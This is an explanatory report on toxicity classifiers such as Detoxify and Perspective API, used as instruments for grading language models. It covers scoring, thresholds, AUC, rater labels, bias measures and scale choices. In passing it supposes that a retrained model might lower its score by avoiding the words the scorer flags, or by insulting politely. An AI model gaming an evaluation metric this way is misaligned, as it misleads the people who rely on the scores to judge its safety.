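# Toxicity classifiers such as Detoxify as measuring instruments for language models

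## Toxicity scores and how they came to grade language models

A toxicity classifier is a small machine-learning model that scores text from 0 to 1. Its developers train it on online comments labelled by human raters, and it gives higher scores to text that more closely resembles the comments people called toxic. Companies first built such classifiers to help moderators review comment sections. Since about 2020, researchers have also run them on the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots, to measure each model's toxicity and rank the models. The two best-known classifiers are Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and Detoxify, an open-source package from the company Unitary.

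Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as any rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Most later classifiers use this definition, although critics dispute that toxic comments reliably drive people away. In this report, *scorer* means any automatic system that gives a text a toxicity score, such as Detoxify, Perspective or a general language model instructed to act as a judge.

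### One sentence through a scorer

Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* gives the example sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay". To score it, Detoxify runs the words through a neural network that outputs a single unbounded number for toxicity, called the *logit*. Large positive logits indicate toxicity, and large negative ones indicate its absence. The *sigmoid* function, 1/(1+e^(−x)), then converts the logit x into a score between 0 and 1. Logits of −2, 0 and 2 become scores of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. A score s can be converted back to its logit with ln(s/(1−s)).

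Unitary reports a score of 99.70 percent for the essay sentence, which corresponds to a logit of about 5.8. Without the word "stupid", a mild adjective that here describes a piece of homework, the score drops to 0.05 percent and the logit falls by more than 13, to about −7.6.

Whoever runs the scorer picks a *threshold* and flags any text that scores at or above it. The usual threshold for Perspective is 0.5. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), an October study of web comments, uses 0.6 for Detoxify. The essay sentence is flagged at either threshold, though few people would call it toxic.

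How much such mistakes matter depends on how often they happen. Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, and suppose people read them all and also run a scorer over them (the counts are invented):

| | People call it toxic | People do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags it | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Scorer does not flag it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *flag rate* is the share of outputs that the scorer flags, 125 in 1,000 or 12.5 percent. The *prevalence* is the share that people would call toxic, here 10 percent. *Sensitivity* is the share of toxic outputs that the scorer flags, 80 out of 100 or 80 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, 45 out of 900 or 5 percent. Raising the threshold can only lower sensitivity and the false positive rate or leave them unchanged, so it can reduce false alarms but also add misses. Someone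 who runs only the scorer sees only the right-hand column of the table, so they have only the 12.5 percent flag rate, which here is a quarter higher than the prevalence.

### From comment sections to language models

Google launched Perspective in February 2017 as a tool for publishers with too many comments to read. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, a New York Times team reviewed an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the newspaper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Perspective was trained on hundreds of thousands of human-labelled comments, and it scored a new comment by its similarity to those people had called toxic. A publisher could use the score to queue comments for a moderator, to warn people as they typed, or to let readers sort a thread. Nieman Lab named The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia as other early testers.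 When a moderator still read the flagged comment, a wrong score wasted a few seconds of their time. By 2021, Google's Jigsaw unit was reporting that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

Users soon found scores that were plainly wrong. By Unitary's account, "I am a gay black woman" scored 87 percent. Jigsaw later ran three public contests on the data-science site Kaggle, each with a large set of labelled comments, and Unitary trained one Detoxify model on the data from each. The software record for Unitary's *Detoxify* dates from November 2020. Unitary hoped that researchers, developers and moderators would use the package to flag extreme cases faster, and would retrain it on their own data. Text written by a language model differs from the Wikipedia and news-site comments the Detoxify models were trained on, and Unitary warned that the models might behave unexpectedly on text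 unlike their training data.

By then other researchers had already moved from scoring comments to scoring language models. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested how easily a language model produces toxic text. They used Perspective to score the text because they had far more than people could read, at least 80 gigabytes in one part of the project. They took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale between 0 and 1. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. This gave about 100,000 prompts, of which about 22,000 themselves score 0.5 or more.

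Toxic text is fairly rare online, so sampling equally from four toxicity ranges gives toxic sentences far more than their natural share. Results on these prompts therefore show how a model behaves under some provocation, and provide little evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet toxic text. Perspective both sorted the source sentences and graded the continuations, so any quirk in its scoring affects the results twice.

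### Two figures for the worst case

Gehman and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations of every prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and boiled the scores down to two figures that most later work has copied. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. If t(p,i) is the score of the i-th continuation of prompt p, and there are N prompts, then

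expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σₚ maxᵢ t(p,i)

toxicity probability = (1/N) × (number of prompts with maxᵢ t(p,i) ≥ 0.5)

Both figures depend only on the top score for each prompt. The other 24 drop out.

Suppose a model continues one prompt five times, and the continuations score 0.04, 0.08, 0.11, 0.32 and 0.57. The maximum is 0.57, and because one score passes 0.5, the prompt counts as 1 towards toxicity probability. If the top score had been 0.49, the maximum would have fallen by only 0.08, but the prompt would have counted as 0. Suppose a second model's continuations score 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.47. Its maximum is 0.47 and the prompt counts as 0, so it does better than the first model on both measures, even though its average score of 0.45 is about twice the first model's 0.22. Which model is less toxic depends on whether one cares about the worst output or the average one.

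*Aya Model* (2024) points out that both figures also rise as a model writes more continuations, because there are more chances for a bad one. If every continuation had a 3 percent chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag would be about 14 percent with five continuations (1 − 0.97⁵) and 53 percent with 25. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, draws ten continuations instead of 25, so its results cannot be compared directly with the original ones.

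Gehman and colleagues got these results for five models of the day. Users can steer CTRL towards a style of text, and CTRL-Wiki is the same model set to write like Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected max., toxic prompts | Expected max., non-toxic prompts | Toxicity prob., toxic prompts | Toxicity prob., non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
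| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The last column shows that about half of the harmless openings led to at least one flagged continuation. Even a low rate of flagged continuations can produce this result. For GPT-2, a toxicity probability of 0.48 over 25 draws requires a flag on only about 2.6 percent of individual continuations if every prompt carries the same risk, and somewhat more if the risk is concentrated in a minority of prompts. The gaps between models are also small, a few hundredths in most cases, while the maximum score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With tens of thousands of prompts, a gap of that size can still be statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that one model is safer.

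### How the scorer became a standard

Developers took up the method quickly. Google's researchers applied it to their own model in *GLaM* (2021) and remarked that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be very problematic for an application. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark usually known as HELM, measured toxicity across many tasks, alongside accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias and efficiency. HELM's main toxicity figure, computed on every core task where the model writes text, is the share of the model's outputs that Perspective scores at 0.5 or more.

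HELM uses Perspective rather than newer and possibly better detectors because other researchers had studied it heavily and knew its limits. That is a fair reason to prefer one imperfect instrument to another, but it doesn't show that Perspective is suitable for grading language models. HELM illustrates the measure with three short continuations, one of them labeled "toxic", which gives a toxicity of 1/3. The words labeled toxic are "son of an immigrant grocer", which insult nobody. The example is only a demonstration, but in a benchmark run no moderator reviews the flags and overrules the mistaken ones.

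HELM also includes a modified version of RealToxicityPrompts. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that HELM draws five continuations per prompt instead of the original 25, so its toxicity results are not comparable with those of papers that followed the original method. Safety test suites added further variants. For instance, *aiXamine* (2025) inverts the measure by reporting the share of continuations that score below 0.5, under the label "Safe".

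Lucy Vasserman, who works on Perspective at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew (2023) that its builders had conversations between people in mind and that using it on generative models was new.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of later work, with 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 treat it as a baseline, testing it or comparing it with other detectors. Another 50 use it to measure online discourse, 29 to filter language models' training data, and 61 to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 are critiques. The total is surely too low, because the researchers found 12 of the papers only by following citations and could not get the full text of 57 candidates. Hartmann and colleagues argue that when Perspective both filters a model's training data and evaluates its output, its errors become invisible, because the evaluation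 cannot detect what the filter wrongly removed.

### The end of Perspective, and what remains

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. From January, nobody will be able to run RealToxicityPrompts or HELM's toxicity measure in its original form, either to compare a new model with earlier ones or to recheck the earlier results. Rechecking was already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the service from time to time without version numbers. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored HELM's stored outputs in 2023, the ranking of the models changed.

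To preserve some of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues collected them for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, between May and August 2026 and published them. Anyone can now run another scorer over the same texts and see how far it agrees with Perspective, but the archive doesn't cover text that models write later.

Researchers kept using Perspective until its shutdown. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (January 2026) counts an output as toxic if it scores above 50 percent. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (May 2026) calls scores of 0.5 and above a "Danger Zone" and treats those outputs as unsafe for production use, which relies heavily on a single number. Other researchers have stopped using Perspective. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as judge instead, on the grounds that an outside service can change between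 versions.

Detoxify is the most used open alternative, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and anyone can keep a fixed copy. Researchers were already using it in place of Perspective before the closure. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, a method for making models less toxic, kept the 25 continuations and both summary figures but computed the figures from Detoxify scores, with Perspective results in an appendix. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, did the same with a method that rewrites toxic training text. After further training on the rewritten text, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18, and its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.43 to 0.20. The method also uses Detoxify to choose the training text. It generates several rewrites of each passage and keeps the one that best combines a low Detoxify score with closeness to the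 original meaning.

Those numbers may well mean that the retrained model writes less toxic text. A similar drop could also occur if the model had only learned to avoid the words Detoxify scores highly, or if its style happened to set off fewer false alarms. Hundreds of published comparisons have this form, with one scorer, one threshold and two models, and they raise the same question of what one can conclude when one model scores lower than another.

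## How Detoxify was trained and what its test results establish

The meaning of a Detoxify score depends first on the question its human raters answered, which had four options. *Very toxic* meant a very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comment that was very likely to make someone leave a discussion or give up on sharing their view. *Toxic* closely followed Perspective's definition, with "somewhat likely" in place of "likely". The other two options were *hard to say* and *not toxic*.

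### From raters to labels

The number of people who rated each comment varies a good deal. Unitary describes each label as the combined ratings of up to ten people, but some comments had far more raters. *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article by Detoxify's makers, puts the number at up to thousands for some comments, partly because of how the organisers checked raters' accuracy. *"You" Is Not Toxic* found that 66 percent of the comments from Civil Comments, a defunct service that ran comment sections for news sites, have four raters.

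With four raters, the measurement is coarse, because the share who call a comment toxic can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A common rule treats a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters chose "very toxic" or "toxic". A comment rated "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic" just qualifies, but it would not if the second rater had picked "hard to say". This matters because raters do disagree. In the Civil Comments data, a single rater flags 6 percent of the non-toxic comments that contain no "you", and 10 percent of those that contain it four or more times.

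Counting raters this way also discards severity, because "very toxic" and "toxic" count the same. A higher label means that more raters called the comment toxic, not necessarily that the comment is worse. A mildly rude comment gets a 1 if every rater calls it toxic, while a vicious insult in coded language gets 0.4 if only four raters in ten recognise it, and after rounding it counts as not toxic.

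The Civil Comments raters saw each comment without the one it replied to, and other studies have found that showing the earlier comment changes people's ratings. Scoring a chatbot's answer without the user's question omits the same kind of context.

### Three contests and three models

Detoxify's training data came from three Jigsaw contests. The 2018 contest used comments from Wikipedia, and entrants had to build a model that could distinguish several kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults. The 2019 contest used the archive of 1.8 million comments released by Civil Comments, which had closed in 2017. About 8 percent of these comments are labelled toxic, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). Entrants in that contest had to recognise toxicity without penalising comments just for mentioning a group of people. The 2020 contest combined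 both collections, and entrants had to build a model that worked in several languages after training on English.

Unitary found that none of the contest models had been released publicly, so it trained its own, borrowing ideas from the best entries. The winning entries averaged many models, whereas Detoxify uses one per contest. These are the figures on Unitary's current page:

| Detoxify model | Training comments | Base network | What the contest measured | Detoxify | Best entry |
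|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | Wikipedia | BERT | AUC, averaged over six labels | 0.9864 | 0.9886 |
| unbiased | Civil Comments, later also Wikipedia | RoBERTa | AUC combined with three bias measures | 0.9374 | 0.9473 |
| multilingual | both, with translations | XLM-RoBERTa | AUC for the toxicity label | 0.9211 | 0.9536 |

Unitary started with general language models that Google and Facebook had trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, and trained each one further on the labelled comments. Google released BERT in 2018. RoBERTa is Facebook's version of BERT with much longer training, and XLM-RoBERTa extends it to 100 languages. Unitary recommends the multilingual model for only seven languages: English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian.

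Each model has a separate output for each label. The original model has six: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The unbiased model adds an output for sexually explicit content and nine for identities that a comment might mention, such as "female", "muslim" or "black". The package normally leaves these nine out of its results because they are meant for reducing bias during training, as a maintainer explains in the GitHub discussion *Unbiased model not returning identity labels*.

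Unitary has replaced some Detoxify models without changing their names. In September 2021 it replaced the unbiased model with one trained on the data from the first two contests, which raised the score from 0.9364 to 0.9374. A month later it replaced the multilingual model, and the test AUC rose from 0.8971 to 0.9211. Papers that identify the classifier only as "Detoxify" may therefore have used different models.

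### The loss, and what a score of 0.8 could mean

Training needs a number for how wrong a score is. Detoxify uses *binary cross-entropy*. If y is a comment's label and s is the model's score, then

loss = −[y ln(s) + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

For a comment labelled toxic (y = 1), a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. When there are several labels, the model computes a loss for each one and combines them. Training then adjusts the network in many small steps to lower the loss over all the comments.

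What the model learns to output depends on the label y, which can be either a yes/no label (1 if enough raters called the comment toxic, 0 otherwise) or the fraction of raters who called it toxic. According to *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021), the Wikipedia comments are labeled 0 or 1 by the majority of raters, while the Civil Comments are labeled with the fraction. The original model was trained on the Wikipedia comments, so it learned from yes/no labels.

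Unitary's documentation doesn't specify whether it kept the fractions or rounded them to train the unbiased model. It probably rounded them, since the contest rounded the fractions at 0.5 to score the entries. Laura Hanu of Unitary, replying on GitHub to pentegroom (2021), in *Mismatched results between your lib vs huggingface*, also described both the original and unbiased models as "trained with multiple correct answers", which fits yes/no labels better than fractions. The multilingual model was trained on the same two collections, so the same reasoning probably applies to it.

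If the model cannot tell a group of texts apart, it gives them all the same score, s. Their average loss is then −[m ln(s) + (1 − m) ln(1 − s)], where m is their average label. The derivative of this loss with respect to s is (s − m)/(s(1 − s)), which is zero when s = m, so the best possible score is the average label. If the labels are fractions, an ideal score of 0.8 means that 80 percent of people would call such a text toxic. If they are yes/no labels, it means that 80 percent of such texts got toxic votes from enough raters.

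These can be quite far apart. Suppose that every text has four raters who vote independently, and that two toxic votes are enough for a "yes". An ideal scorer would then give these scores:

| Share of people who would call the text toxic | Ideal score, trained on fractions | Ideal score, trained on yes/no labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.97 |

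Under yes/no training, a score of 0.8 would correspond to a text that only about 58 percent of people call toxic. A text that 40 percent of people call toxic would already pass the usual threshold of 0.5. With ten raters instead of four, and five votes needed, the same text would score 0.37 and fall below the threshold. So the number of raters Jigsaw hired affects which texts count as toxic, even for a scorer that makes no mistakes. Real scores can differ from these ideal values, and only a comparison with human ratings can show by how much.

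### Extra weight for comments about identities

Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a high score because words for such groups appeared so often in toxic training comments. For the 2019 contest, Jigsaw asked raters to mark references to gender, sexual orientation, religion, race, ethnicity, disability and mental illness. Most comments in the first release had no such marks. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that roughly 250,000 did.

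Unitary used the identity labels in two ways, following one of the leading contest entries. It added a second loss for predicting which identities a comment mentions, to help the network separate "this comment is about Muslims" from "this comment is toxic". It also gave the toxicity loss more weight on comments with identity labels. If that weight were doubled, for illustration, the loss on a harmless comment wrongly scored 0.9 would rise from 2.3 to 4.6. Doubling the loss doesn't change which score minimizes it. But a network of limited size cannot get every comment right, and the extra weight makes it fit comments with identity labels better, possibly at the expense of others.

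### AUC on six texts

The contests judged the models by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. The curve plots sensitivity against false positive rate at every possible threshold. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that scores every toxic text above every non-toxic one gets 1.

Here are six invented texts, with their scores and with two rescaled versions of the same scores:

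| Text | People call it toxic | Score | Score squared | Square root of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| B | yes | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| C | no | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| D | yes | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| E | no | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| F | no | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Three toxic and three non-toxic texts make nine pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic text. A and B each score higher than all three non-toxic texts, and D scores higher than E and F but lower than C. The toxic text therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

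Squaring the scores or taking their square roots changes every number in the table but not the order of the texts, so every pair comes out as before and the AUC is still 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the original scores flag three texts, the squared scores one, and the square roots four, with sensitivities of 67, 33 and 100 percent. All three versions would tie in a contest judged by AUC, but a language model that wrote these six texts would have a flag rate of 50, 17 or 67 percent, depending on the version used.

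Any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores, including the sigmoid, leaves AUC unchanged, so a model's AUC is the same whether one computes it from logits or from scores. For the same reason, a high AUC is no evidence that 80 percent of texts scored 0.8 are toxic, or that 0.5 is a sensible threshold.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that most flags are right, because the share of correct flags depends on how common toxic texts are and AUC doesn't. Suppose a scorer has an AUC of 0.94 and its logits form two equally wide bell curves, one for toxic texts and one for the rest. A threshold that flags 5 percent of non-toxic texts would catch about 71 percent of toxic ones. In a collection where 8 percent of texts are toxic, as in Civil Comments, about 45 percent of the flags would be false alarms.

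### Three bias measures in one score

The unbiased model's 0.9374 is not a plain AUC. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed a set of measures for the different ways a scorer's results can vary between groups without fixing a threshold, and the 2019 contest used three of them. For each identity, the contest computed AUC on three selections of comments:

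- *Subgroup AUC* compares toxic and non-toxic comments that all mention the identity.
- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention it with non-toxic comments that do. It is low when harmless mentions of the identity get high scores.
- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic comments that don't mention it with toxic comments that do. It is low when abuse aimed at the group gets low scores.

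Suppose a scorer added 2 to the logit of every comment that mentions Muslims. The order of those comments would stay the same, so the subgroup AUC would not change. The BPSN AUC would fall, because harmless comments about Muslims would now outrank some toxic comments about other things. The BNSP AUC would rise, so a very high BNSP AUC can indicate bias when the BPSN AUC is low.

The contest then condensed all this into one number. It averaged each measure over the nine identities with a *generalised mean*, which gives low values extra influence:

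M = ((1/9) × Σ mᵍ⁻⁵)^(−1/5)

where mᵍ is the AUC for identity g. The final score is one quarter of the overall AUC plus one quarter of each of the three M values.

The generalised mean gives low scores only mildly more influence than an ordinary average would. Imagine a model with an AUC of 0.95 on everything, except that its BPSN AUC for one identity is 0.75. In a quarter of comparisons, it would rate a harmless comment mentioning that group as more toxic than a toxic comment that doesn't mention it. Its ordinary average BPSN AUC over nine identities would be 0.928, and the generalised mean would be 0.908. Its final score would still be 0.940, slightly higher than Detoxify's 0.9374. Detoxify's score is therefore compatible with a serious problem for one group, and readers cannot tell whether there is one because Unitary's page gives only the combined score. The contest also left out any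 identity with 500 or fewer examples in the test set, so the score is no evidence about those groups.

Unitary's three main scores for Detoxify measure different things, so the original model's 0.9864 doesn't mean that it detects toxicity better than the unbiased model. The 0.9864 is also an average over six labels, while researchers who grade language models usually use only the toxicity output.

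### How much AUC depends on the test comments

AUC depends heavily on how easy the test comments are. Suppose 90 percent of the non-toxic comments are obviously harmless, and the scorer always ranks them below the toxic ones. On the other 10 percent, which contain swearing, sarcasm or quoted insults, it does no better than chance. The AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which looks excellent. If all the non-toxic comments were difficult ones, the same scorer would have an AUC of 0.5.

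Detoxify's reported scores vary with the test. An earlier Unitary model card gives the multilingual model an AUC of 0.917 on the contest's validation set, a practice set with published labels, and warns that this figure isn't comparable with the test results. The test figure before the 2021 update was 0.897. If both figures belong to the same model, its score was 0.02 lower on the test comments. The current model's AUC ranges from 0.892 for Italian comments to 0.972 for Turkish ones. Detoxify may be better at Turkish, or the Turkish test comments may be easier to classify.

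Language model output differs from Detoxify's training data more than the test comments do, because those comments came from the same sources as the training data. Modern chatbots rarely produce the plain abuse found in those comments, so a comparison between two chatbots is likely to depend on borderline texts. The contest scores are good evidence that Detoxify can sort comments like those it was trained on. To find out whether it can also sort chatbot output, someone has to collect human ratings of that output and test Detoxify against them.

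### When softmax replaced the sigmoid

Even with the right model, processing the logits incorrectly can produce wrong scores. This happened on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, where Unitary also published Detoxify. In 2021 a user named pentegroom noticed that "This will not end well for you or your family" got a toxicity score of 0.029 from Unitary's own package and 0.906 on Hugging Face.

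Hanu explained the difference. The package applies a sigmoid to each logit separately. Hugging Face's software assumed that a model with several labels must choose one, so it applied the *softmax* function, which divides a total of 1 among the labels. For K labels with logits x₁ to x_K, the softmax score of label k is

exp(x_k) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_K))

A toxicity score of 0.029 corresponds to a logit of about −3.5, so the model rated the sentence harmless. For softmax to turn that logit into a score of 0.906, the other five logits must average about −7.4, so the model gave threats, obscenity and the other labels even lower scores. Softmax only compares the labels with each other, so "toxic" scored high because it was the most likely of six unlikely labels. Subtracting 5 from all six logits would leave the softmax score at 0.906, but the sigmoid score would drop to 0.0002.

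Pentegroom thought the Hugging Face scores were better, understandably, because the sentence is a veiled threat. "You won't see the sun rise tomorrow" also scored 0.607 there, against 0.002 in the package. But softmax had not detected the threats. Hanu found that softmax gave arbitrary-looking results on neutral sentences. It also gave the open threat "I will kill you" a toxicity score of only 0.514, because softmax scores must sum to 1 across the labels and "threat" scored 0.458. With the sigmoid, "toxic" scores 0.907 and "threat" 0.897.

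Softmax scored the veiled threat far above the open one, while the sigmoid ranks them the other way round. This is a more serious fault than squaring every score, because it changes the order of the texts, so the published AUC figures no longer apply. Hanu noted that Unitary had validated its models only with the sigmoid.

Hugging Face later added an option to apply the sigmoid. With it, "shut up, you idiot!" scores 0.995 for toxic, 0.959 for insult and 0.871 for obscene. These scores add up to far more than 1, as they should when several labels fit. Unitary still warns in its model cards that the Hugging Face models give different results from the package, and the card for the unbiased model showed nearly 75,000 downloads in a month. A paper that reports Detoxify scores therefore needs to state where the model came from and which function produced the scores.

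### What its makers warn about

Unitary acknowledges that swearing and insulting words usually produce a high score whatever the writer's tone or intent, including in jokes and self-deprecating remarks. The "stupid essay" sentence showed this effect. The company adds that this could disadvantage vulnerable minorities, and that all three models, including the one called "unbiased", probably retain some bias.

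Detoxify does more than look for swear words, though. It gives "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 91 percent, although none of those words is offensive by itself. It has more difficulty with kinds of hostility that were less common in its training data. Hanu said she wouldn't necessarily expect high scores for the veiled threats, because the models do poorly on subtle examples. In Scientific American, the makers warn more strongly that Detoxify is likely to fail on kinds of toxic language that were not in its training data. A language model that insults people politely could therefore get a low toxicity score because Detoxify missed the insults.

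Unitary advises users to treat a score as a sign of potential toxicity and to retrain the models on their own data. Retraining is sensible for a moderator. A laboratory that retrains Detoxify to compare language models also gets a more suitable scorer, but it can no longer compare its results directly with anyone else's.

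## What the logit and probability scales do to a comparison of models

Comparisons between language models usually use average scores, which, unlike AUC, depend on the scale of the scores. For example, AWS's evaluation tool reports the average toxicity score, and its Studio interface uses Detoxify's unbiased model by default. Averaging the logits instead would reverse the ranking for some pairs of models.

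### What the sigmoid compresses

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, s/(1 − s), which are 4 to 1 for a score of 0.8. Adding a fixed amount to the logit therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Adding 1 multiplies them by about 2.7, and adding 2 by about 7.4. How far the score moves depends heavily on where it starts:

| Score before | Logit before | Logit after adding 2 | Score after | Rise in score |
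|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −4.91 | 0.0073 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −2.60 | 0.069 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 6.60 | 0.9986 | 0.009 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 8.91 | 0.9999 | 0.001 |

The slope of the sigmoid at score s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at scores of 0.01 and 0.99. The same small change in logit therefore changes the score about 25 times as much at 0.5 as at 0.01 or 0.99.

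In the essay sentence from Unitary, the word "stupid" raises the odds from about 1 in 2,000 to 332 to 1, a factor of roughly 660,000. A second word with the same effect would multiply the odds by another 660,000 but raise the score by less than 0.003, because the score is already 0.997. The midpoint between the versions with and without "stupid" also depends on the scale. Their average score is 0.499, while their average logit is −0.9, which corresponds to a score of 0.29.

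Logits are useful for studying how a scorer works. The network's last layer computes the logit by adding up weighted features of the text. If toxic texts become more or less common and nothing else changes, an ideal classifier's logits all shift by the same amount. Recovering logits from published scores requires precise scores, because a score rounded to 0 or 1 has no finite logit.

### Two averages, two rankings

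Suppose model A writes 98 outputs that score 0.001 and two that score 0.99, while all 100 of model B's outputs score 0.01. Model A has a realistic shape. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, most of GPT-2's outputs scored near zero and 4.2 percent scored above 0.5. The table compares the two models on four scales that all keep the texts in the same order:

| What is averaged | Model A | Model B | Which looks more toxic |
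|---|---|---|---|
| s (the score) | 0.021 | 0.010 | A |
| ln(s/(1 − s)) (the logit) | −6.7 | −4.6 | B |
| ln(s) | −6.8 | −4.6 | B |
| −ln(1 − s) | 0.093 | 0.010 | A |

The logit stretches both ends of the score scale. Taking ln(s) stretches only the bottom, where B's outputs score well above most of A's. Taking −ln(1 − s) stretches only the top, where A has two outputs and B has none.

If the scorer is calibrated, the mean score estimates the share of outputs people would call toxic, which is about 2% for A and 1% for B. The mean logit describes the typical output, which scores 0.001 for A and 0.01 for B, so B is worse on this scale and A's two extreme outputs have little effect. Even if 20 of A's 100 outputs scored 0.99, its mean logit would be −4.61, still slightly below B's −4.60. The mean logit is therefore a poor summary for anyone worried about toxic output. It is better suited to measuring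 whether further training has shifted a model's writing as a whole.

A flag rate is the same on each of these scales if the threshold is converted too. A score of 0.7, which Detoxify's maintainers suggested as a starting threshold in a GitHub discussion, is a logit of 0.85, and the same texts pass either way. At a score threshold of 0.5, the flag rates are 2 percent for A and zero for B on every scale. Applying 0.5 directly to logits would be a mistake, because a logit of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.62.

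### When rescaling cannot reverse the order

Economists face the same problem in happiness surveys. A respondent who answers "pretty happy" is happier than one who answers "not too happy", but nobody knows by how much, so the numbers assigned to the answers are arbitrary apart from their order. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) show in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* that the order of two groups' means survives every increasing rescaling if and only if one group *first-order stochastically dominates* the other.

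For toxicity scores, this means that one model's flag rate must be at least as high as the other's at every threshold. A and B fail this test because A has the higher flag rate at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.005 A's is 2 percent while B's is 100 percent. Whenever flag rates cross like this, some increasing rescaling reverses the order of the means. Researchers can check for a crossing by plotting both models' flag rates against the threshold. If the curves never cross, the choice of scale doesn't affect which model has the higher mean.

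*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recommends that researchers routinely check whether any increasing rescaling could reverse a survey result. Many results pass this check. In the paper's example from American survey data, no such rescaling could reverse the link between unemployment and lower life evaluation.

Chen and colleagues propose comparing medians, because an increasing rescaling cannot change which of two medians is higher. This works well for happiness but badly for toxicity. Model A's median score is 0.001, and it would still be 0.001 if 49 of the model's 100 outputs scored 0.99.

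### Saturation near 1

A scorer has *saturated* when many texts score close to 1, where large differences in logit become tiny differences in score. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) found a similar effect in a broader test of social harm. Three language models rated 11 models' answers to 901 sensitive prompts for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. The researchers combined the ratings into one harm score between 0 and 1 and took its *tail average*, here the mean over the worst 5 percent of prompts.

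Ten of the 11 models had tail averages between 0.96 and 0.998. Converting each toxicity score s to −ln(1 − s) before averaging spread the same ten from 3.5 to 8.4 and reversed the order of two of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked worse than Qwen3-235B on the 0-to-1 scale (0.971 against 0.967) but slightly better on the converted scale (3.87 against 3.90). The averages on both scales cover the same prompts, so the change of scale alone caused the reversal.

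The gaps between those two models are very small, and Abhishek and colleagues found that some neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable, so the swap is weak evidence of which model is safer. The stretched scale spreads the models out, which the researchers consider an advantage, but they also say that only the order of their harm scores is meaningful. If so, a gap of 2 on the stretched scale has no fixed meaning either.

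### The tail index

A flag rate does not measure how far outputs exceed the threshold. The *tail index*, from the statistics of rare extremes, is meant to describe this. An analyst keeps only the outputs above a high cut-off and looks at how quickly they become rarer as scores rise. If the index is 0, each equal step up the scale removes the same fraction of the remaining outputs. If it is positive, that fraction shrinks with each step, and outputs far above the cut-off remain fairly common. If it is negative, the scores have an upper limit.

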